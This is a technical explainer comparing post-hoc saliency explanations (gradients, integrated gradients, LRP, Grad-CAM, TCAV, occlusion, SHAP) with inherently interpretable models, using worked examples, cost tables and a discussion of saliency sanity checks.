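# Saliency Explanations Added After Training versus Models Built to Be Interpretable

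## What separates an explanation added after training from a model built to be interpretable?

A neural network calculates its output, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence, using constants learned from training examples. The output comes without an explanation, and researchers have two broad ways of supplying one. In post-hoc explanation, they leave the trained network unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards, most often a heat map that marks the parts of the image that mattered. Alternatively, they can design the network so that people can read some of the quantities it calculates with. For instance, a bird classifier might first estimate named features such as wing colour and beak shape, then derive the species from those estimates alone. This is a built-in interpretable model, which much of the literature calls "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable.

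Developers want explanations to help them find errors. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, retells a case in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals, knowing their risk was higher, had given them faster and closer care. A model that learned this pattern would rate them as low-risk. Doctors, judges and the people their decisions affect want to check individual decisions. Auditors look for faults that nobody thought to measure. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, imagine an explanation showing that the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" is important to a hiring model; a fairness metric would need a record of each applicant's gender to find the same bias. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what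 their explanations were for, 52.9% named debugging, 58.8% named enhancing trust and only 8.8% named compliance with regulations. The sample is small, but the popularity of trust as a goal is a problem, because a wrong explanation can raise trust as well as a right one.

### One classifier, from pixels to logits

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and great white shark. Its input is a 224 by 224 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. According to the documentation for *resnet50*, the version in the popular software library PyTorch, the network has 25,557,032 weights. These are the constants it multiplies by and adds, which are set during training and then stay the same for every picture. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for this architecture, produced by different training recipes. On test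 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the network's top prediction is right 76.1% of the time with the older set and 80.9% with the newer one. The two sets of weights make two different models, so each needs its own explanation.

Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for one picture, so they change with the picture. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, which describes another trained copy of the network, lists 11.1 million of them. Most are arranged in grids called feature maps. To make a feature map, the network slides a small filter across the picture, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Early in ResNet-50 there are 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 cells. Later maps are coarser and more numerous, and the last stage has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell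 in these last maps corresponds to a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in the picture, but it also draws on a wider area around that square.

The final steps are short. The network averages each of the 2,048 maps into a single number and then forms a weighted sum of those numbers for every class. In the notation of *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced one of the most popular heat-map methods, the score for class *c* is

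Y^c = Σ_k w_k^c · F^k,

where F^k is the average of feature map *k* and w_k^c is the weight that connects this map to the class. The score is the class's logit. A last function, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities, as *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses ResNet-50, lays out layer by layer. Explanations usually concern the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason when they generated images to represent a class: the probability of "goldfish" can go up merely because the score of "tench" has gone down.

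The remaining term is the gradient. If one colour value of one pixel changes very slightly, the goldfish logit changes a little too, and the ratio of the logit's change to the colour value's change is the derivative of the logit with respect to that value. The gradient is the list of all 150,528 such ratios. It exists because the whole network is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, as the course notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* put it. A computer obtains the gradient in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That goes further than the definition, under which a large gradient means only that a small change at this pixel would move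 the score more than the same change elsewhere.

### Why a deep network has no short list of weights

In the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, the weights 3 and 1 are already the explanation. Raising x₁ by one always raises the output by three, and the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the output is 13, of which the first input contributed 3 and the second 10. So even in this model, the input it is more sensitive to may not be the one that contributed more. But anyone can read both sensitivity and contribution off the weights and inputs, which fully account for the output.

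Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight gives its importance to the class score. This reasoning fails for a deep network because the score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels.

Networks like ResNet-50 apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after most of their layers. Adding even one ReLU to a linear model splits its inputs into two regions with different weights, so a single list of weights no longer describes the whole model. Take g = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 6). At the point (2, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is (3, 1), the same as without the ReLU. At (1, 1), the sum inside is negative, so the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0), and neither input appears to matter.

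*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into pieces and computes a different linear function (plus a constant) on each. The active units determine which piece an input falls into, and the number of pieces may grow exponentially with depth, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). For a given photograph, the gradient is therefore an exact list of weights, but only for the piece that contains that photograph, and a slightly different photograph may lie in another piece.

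Printing all 25 million weights of a deep network would leave nothing out, but nobody could use the result. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) mentions this option as arguably the least abstract explanation possible. Every practical explanation has to be much shorter than the network, and the two approaches differ in where they get the shorter account.

### The test of the computation path

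A post-hoc explanation is computed from a model that is already trained, and computing it does not change the model. In a model built to be interpretable, the explanation consists of quantities the model uses to reach its output. In their survey of language models with readable parts, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into a test they call causal necessity. The interpretable components must lie on the path of computation that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output.

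The linear model passes the test because changing its coefficient of 3 to 0 changes f. The bird classifier also passes, because overwriting the wing colour estimate in its layer of named features, called a concept bottleneck, can change the predicted species. A heat map over a picture classified by ResNet-50 fails, because repainting the map doesn't change the logits. Probes also fail. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept, such as grammatical number, in a network's activations. Deleting the probe doesn't change the network, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network may never use it.

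The test is pass or fail, so it handles certain models poorly. Some concept bottlenecks have a side channel, which can carry unnamed information to the output without going through the concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance. That fits the test as worded, because changing a concept still changes the output. But a model could pass even if most of its decision depended on information from the side channel.

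Attention weights in older language models are part of the computation, but the usual reading of them can still be wrong. These models use the weights to compute a weighted sum over the positions in a sentence. Madsen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that a recurrent network has already mixed the words by then, so a large weight on the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word was important. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its makers have to verify with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods.

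Moshkovitz and colleagues define "interpretable" more strictly than Gao and colleagues do, reserving the word for models whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. They conclude that large language models have no known interpretable version, though Gao and colleagues surveyed five families of designs for one in the same year. Much of this disagreement is about the definition. A concept bottleneck on top of a ResNet-50, for example, has a readable last step after 25 million unreadable weights, so it passes the path test but does not meet the stricter definition.

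### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it matches what the model computes, and it can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge is reading a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

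Usually nobody knows the true reasons for a network's output, which makes an unfaithful heat map hard to detect. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a network that they knew could not use part of the image. They modified VGG16, an older image classifier, by holding at zero throughout training every weight leading from the lower nine rows of its final 14-by-14 feature maps to the layers that follow. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect any logit. The network was still a decent classifier, with the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

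They then made 200 test pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead strip at the bottom. Half were spliced from ImageNet photographs and half came from an image generator. Grad-CAM put heat on the lower animal as well. The correct score was 0, on a scale where 0 means no heat in the strip and 100 means all of it. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the spliced pictures and 21.6 on the generated ones. Six of the other seven methods also put heat in the strip, and the worst, EigenCAM, had averages above 50.

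These maps look fine to a person because the heat lies on an animal at the bottom of the picture, and the animal belongs to the class the network named. The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for its whole area, so a map that matters in the upper part of the picture also shows up wherever else it is active. HiResCAM, the only method that scored 0, weights each cell separately, but its maps went blank over 61% of the picture, including areas that did influence the output. An ordinary network has no such wall inside it, so the 22.7 figure doesn't measure how wrong Grad-CAM is on ordinary networks. The experiment does show that heat on the right object is not evidence that the model used the object.

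Looking at explanations is therefore a poor way to test them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also do not accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a text explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

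### Three things called a separate explainer

When people say that a post-hoc explanation needs "a separate explainer", they may mean a formula, a set of hand-derived rules or a second neural network. These options require quite different amounts of resources.

The gradient is a formula that applies to any differentiable model and requires no additional training. Someone who swaps ResNet-50's older weights for the newer ones can run the same code as before. However, the old heat maps do not describe the new model, so each picture needs a new backward pass and any check of faithfulness has to be repeated. Some formulas also require a choice for each network. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the feature maps of one layer, which the user has to pick. Perturbation methods, which hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, also work without a separately trained explainer, and they do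 not need a gradient. One of them, LIME, does fit a small linear model around each prediction, as Camburu describes, but that model is used only to explain that prediction and does not have to be maintained.

Other methods consist of rules for particular types of layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit and works backwards, and at each layer a rule divides every unit's share of the score among the units that fed it. The rules are written for a type of layer rather than for particular weight values, so they still apply after retraining. However, Camburu notes that users of methods that depend on a model's internals have to adapt them to each architecture and each new type of layer, which takes more human effort than computation.

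A trained explainer is a second model trained to explain one particular target model. Probes are small examples, and sparse autoencoders are larger ones. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a network's activations as a short list of active features, which researchers then try to name. Of the three approaches, only a trained explainer needs new training for every new model, even one with the same architecture. Two training runs of ResNet-50 both end in 2,048 feature maps, but the 700th map need not respond to the same thing in both, so the mapping an explainer learns from one network's activations does not apply to the other's.

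## How is a saliency map computed from a trained model?

Many methods compute a saliency map by working backwards through the network from one logit, either to the pixels or only to the last feature maps. Perturbation methods only run the network forwards.

### The plain gradient and its flat spots

The oldest method, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, starts from the gradient of one chosen logit, which has three numbers per pixel. It drops their signs and keeps the largest as the pixel's score (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Software then usually rescales the scores before drawing them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 methods, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. This makes the brightest spot equally bright in every map, whether the gradient behind it was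 large or tiny.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that, for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car. Most people instead want to know what makes it a car.

The two questions come apart when the output has stopped rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

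f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave x blank, even though setting x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. It also occurs when the function is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which at x = 1 has an output of 0.993 and a gradient of only 0.034.

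### Input times gradient

In the linear model 3x₁ + x₂, each input contributes its weight times its value. The input-times-gradient method extends this to deep networks by replacing the weights with the gradient, so the score of input *i* is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Montavon and colleagues show that these scores add up exactly to the output in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so the output has no constant part. Most real networks do have biases. For the function from the previous section, max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 6), the scores at the point (2, 1) are 6 and 1, which add up to 7, but the output is 1 because of the bias of −6. A later method called FullGrad also computes the contributions of the biases and adds them to the map, which restores the total.

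Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation. In the one-ReLU network, the score is still 2 × 0 = 0. The multiplication also gives a score of 0 to any input whose value is 0, however much the network depends on that input.

### Averaging over noise: SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered speckle. Wang and colleagues trace SmoothGrad to the observation that the gradient can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad makes N copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

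SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ,

where εₙ is the noise in copy *n*. Some versions average the absolute values instead.

The scores depend on the width of the noise, which the user chooses. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 wherever the noise pushes x below 1 and 0 elsewhere. With noise of standard deviation 1, this happens in about 16% of the copies, so the score is 0.16. With standard deviation 0.5, the score falls to 0.02. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of the network's output averaged over the noise. The cleaner map therefore describes a smoothed version of the model rather than the original. The version with absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

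### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation directly. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies its average by the distance each input has travelled:

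IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the one-ReLU network with baseline 0, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole output.

The score matches the output because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. The scores of all the inputs together must therefore equal f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Computers replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, which introduces some error. In the example, five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to compare the total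 with f(x) − f(x′) each time and add steps if the two aren't close.

They chose the method by axiom because every experiment they thought of could not separate errors of the model from errors of the attribution method and side effects of altering the picture. Their first requirement is that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement at x = 2. The second is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, however they are wired inside. Many paths between baseline and input would satisfy both requirements, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

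The user still has to choose a baseline, and this choice can change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ has changed. Both answers are correct for their baselines. In photographs, a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of 0, because they match the baseline, so the map misses the body of a black object. One remedy, expected gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from a set of examples.

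Even so, researchers have used the method to find real faults. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, several atoms bonded to different neighbours received identical scores. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so the network could not distinguish those atoms.

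### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Guided backpropagation leaves the picture alone and alters how the backward pass treats each ReLU. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through if its input was positive in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, ignores the forward pass at this point and lets through only positive signals. It worked poorly on networks without max-pooling, a layer type that keeps only the largest value in each small area. Guided backpropagation, which its inventors proposed for such networks, applies both conditions. For a signal of +3 or −3 arriving from the layer above, the three rules give:

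| ReLU's input in the forward pass | Arriving signal | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| negative | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting maps show crisp edges and textures, but they are no longer the gradient of the logit. The method discards negative signals, so it loses the evidence against the class. It also still has the saturation problem, because a ReLU that is off blocks every signal. The next section covers whether such maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

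Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the logit, called relevance, in place of a gradient. At each step a unit gives away exactly what it has received, so the total stays the same:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ = f(x),

where Rᵢ is the relevance of pixel value *i*, and Rⱼ and Rₖ are the relevances of units in two neighbouring layers. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which obeys a conservation law at every junction of a circuit and therefore across the whole of it.

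Conservation fixes the total but leaves open how to divide it. Suppose a unit has received relevance 1 and has three units feeding it, with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 2 and −1. Their contributions are 2, 2 and −3, which add up to the unit's value of 1. A common rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions only:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ w⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ w⁺ᵢₖ) Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the activation of the lower unit and w⁺ⱼₖ is its weight to unit *k* if that weight is positive, and 0 otherwise. A more general rule hands out α times the relevance among the positive contributions and takes back β times the relevance from the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The rule above is the case α = 1, β = 0.

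| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all contributions | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy conservation, but they differ in whether the third unit counted against the output, and by how much. Montavon and colleagues choose between the rules based on experience. The α = 2 rule worked well on CaffeNet, an older image classifier, while the α = 1 rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They also recommend using networks with few fully connected layers, average-pooling or sum-pooling rather than max-pooling, and biases kept at or below zero during training, and they suggest that people without such a network consider training one. LRP doesn't require this, but following the advice means designing the model partly around the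 explanation, even though LRP is a method for explaining finished models.

The shares can also depend on wiring that doesn't affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which compute the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. If LRP divides relevance in proportion to all contributions and gives none to the constants, the inputs score 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey state in a table in their survey that LRP treats equivalent networks the same under its standard rules, but this counterexample uses only the most basic of those rules.

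### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Class activation maps stop at the network's last feature maps, which are coarse but respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The original method, CAM, follows from rearranging a sum. Written out cell by cell, the previous section's formula for ResNet-50's logit of class *c* is

Y^c = Σₖ wₖ^c · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map *k* in cell (i, j) and Z is the number of cells. Adding up in a different order gives the same result:

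Y^c = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ^c Aᵏᵢⱼ ].

The square bracket now holds one number for each cell, and these numbers are the class activation map. Their average, plus any constant the last layer adds for the class, is the logit.

Grad-CAM needs no such weights wₖ^c. It measures the importance of a feature map by the average gradient of the logit over the map's cells, and then keeps only the positive part of the weighted sum:

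αₖ^c = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Y^c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ^c Aᵏ ).

In a network that suits CAM, a small change to any cell of map *k* changes the logit by wₖ^c/Z times that amount, so αₖ^c = wₖ^c/Z. CAM and Grad-CAM then differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the colours, and by Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

For example, take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class:

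| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | CAM (2 × map 1 − map 2) | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 6 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The logit is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2, which is also the average of the CAM column. Grad-CAM's weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25, so its map before the ReLU is a quarter of the CAM. The ReLU then removes the top right cell, where map 2 outweighed map 1. *Grad-CAM* includes this step because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, the share of images on which the map failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the finished map no longer accounts for the logit, because the ReLU removes the evidence against the class.

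For display, the software enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture. With ResNet-50, it stretches 7 by 7 cells over 224 by 224 pixels, so the heat map's smooth outline comes from interpolation. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map.

CAM works only if the network averages its feature maps and passes the results directly to a single layer of weights. ResNet-50 does this, but VGG-16 passes its feature maps through several fully connected layers first. To use CAM on VGG-16, researchers had to replace those layers and retrain the network, and *Grad-CAM* reports that its ImageNet error rate rose from 30.38% to 33.40%. CAM is therefore partly built into the model. The network averages the map's cells to get the logit, so changing a cell changes the output, but this requires a suitable architecture. CAM doesn't make the feature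 maps themselves any more readable.

Grad-CAM needs only a differentiable path from the feature maps to an output, so it works on VGG-16 without the retraining that CAM requires. It also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. On VGG-16, it located objects about as well as CAM, slightly better when only the top prediction counted and slightly worse when the top five did.

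Averaging the gradient over a feature map discards information about which cells affect the logit. Suppose the layers after the feature maps were different, and the logit in the example depended only on the top left cell of map 1, with a gradient of 2 there and 0 in every other cell. The average gradient would still be 0.5, so Grad-CAM would give the four cells 2, 1, 0 and 1, highlighting two cells that have no influence. This is how heat ended up in the dead strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment. HiResCAM multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding up, and would give 8, 0, 0 and 0. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It applies each feature map to the picture as a soft mask and takes the map's weight from the score the network then produces.

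### Concepts instead of pixels

A heat map over a photo of a zebra can show that the flank affected the model's prediction, but not whether the stripes did. To address this, researchers use concept activation vectors, and a test built on them called TCAV, to look for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a named concept, such as stripes.

The user collects a set of pictures that show a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and points towards the striped examples.

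TCAV then takes the gradient of the zebra logit Y with respect to the layer's activations. For one zebra photograph, the product ∇Y · v measures how the logit would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped". In a layer with two activations, if the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the product is positive. Because any set of pictures yields some direction, users repeat the procedure with different random sets and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from those of random directions.

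TCAV thus explains a class over many pictures, so Sarpong and Commey treat it as a separate line of research from attribution. It is still a post-hoc method because it leaves the network unchanged. The vector comes from a small classifier trained on one network's activations. The user has to supply the concepts, so TCAV cannot find one that nobody thought to test. It can also miss a concept whose effect has saturated, because it relies on the gradient at one point.

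### Hiding parts of the picture

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture with grey or black, runs the network again, and uses the drop in score, f(x) − f(x without the patch), as the patch's saliency value. It then moves to another patch and repeats. In the one-ReLU example, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion detects the contribution that the gradient missed.

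Covering one part of a picture at a time can miss evidence that appears in two parts. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 if either input is 1. At the point (1, 1), covering x₁ leaves the output at 1, and so does covering x₂, so both score 0. RISE covers many parts at once. It generates thousands of random masks, runs the network on each masked picture, and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible.

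LIME also hides random combinations of regions, usually patches of similar colour known as superpixels. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which regions were visible, giving more weight to the masked pictures most similar to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP scores the regions of a picture using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the regions as the players. Starting from a fully hidden picture, the regions are revealed one at a time, and each region's score is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In the example with two redundant inputs, whichever is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the full picture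 and the output with everything hidden.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of regions. For a picture cut into 49 squares, that is 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, forward passes. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it used every combination.

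The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 because neither can raise the output on its own from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe this case and call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

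All perturbation methods also require a choice of how to hide part of the image. Grey, black and blurred patches give different scores, and each can produce an image unlike any in the network's training data.

### How many passes one explanation takes

Running the network is the main computation in all of these methods, so the number of passes is a convenient measure of how much computation each method needs, regardless of hardware.

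| Method | Passes for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20 to 300 forward and as many backward |
| CAM | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Score-CAM | about 1 forward per feature map (2,048 for ResNet-50's last stage) |
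| TCAV | 1 forward per concept or random picture, then 1 forward and 1 partial backward per picture of the class |
| Occlusion | 1 forward per patch position, plus 1 for the whole picture |
| RISE | 1 forward per mask, usually thousands |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sampled combination |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 to the power of the number of regions, all forward |

The amount of computation perturbation methods need depends heavily on how fine a map the user wants. Covering a 224 by 224 pixel picture with non-overlapping squares of 32 by 32 pixels takes 49 positions, but centring a patch on every pixel takes 50,176.

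Nishankar and colleagues measured the time per explanation on one graphics processor, averaged over 1,000 pictures and eight networks. Grad-CAM took 26.5 milliseconds, the plain gradient 31.9, integrated gradients 480, RISE 670, LIME about 1,490 and occlusion about 11,000. Small differences between these times mean little. SmoothGrad took only 20.9 milliseconds, less than the single gradient it is supposed to repeat, so the difference must reflect how the software ran and not the amount of arithmetic. The large differences matter more, since explaining all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take more than six days with occlusion and about 22 minutes with Grad-CAM.

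## Does a saliency map show what the model has learned?

An edge detector is a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture. It needs no trained network or training data, but its output can look very much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluded from this resemblance that people cannot tell by eye whether a map depends on the model behind it. They proposed two tests to measure this dependence. Later studies have extended and disputed the tests.

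### Random weights and shuffled labels

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so destroying them should change any map that reflects that learning. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a picture, then replaced the weights with random numbers block by block, starting at the output, until nothing learned was left. After each step they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original. Their measures included the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order.

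They ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, the maps still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high. When they included the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture's structure appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Someone who looks only at the brightness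 of such a map could mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it was right on more than 95% of them. The network can only memorise these labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the pictured digit, and integrated gradients preserved the digit's shape, although many of its scores changed sign.

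Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the random-weights test on VGG-16 with more methods. The deconvnet and some versions of LRP were also insensitive to the upper layers. These methods all use a modified backward pass that adds up mainly positive contributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those with an unmodified backward pass responded to random weights.

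### Objections to the random-weights test

An MNIST picture contains one digit and nothing else. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to its strokes, so their saliency maps may look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and extended it to ImageNet, where most pictures have one centred object. They then designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map.

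In one task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network, but only the espresso when applied to the fine-tuned network, as did the plain gradient. These example maps do not show how often the method succeeds, but a few clear examples are enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

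Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures similarity. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the patches are identical, the factor is 1. If both contain unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. A "saliency method" that printed fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient maps do so well on this test.

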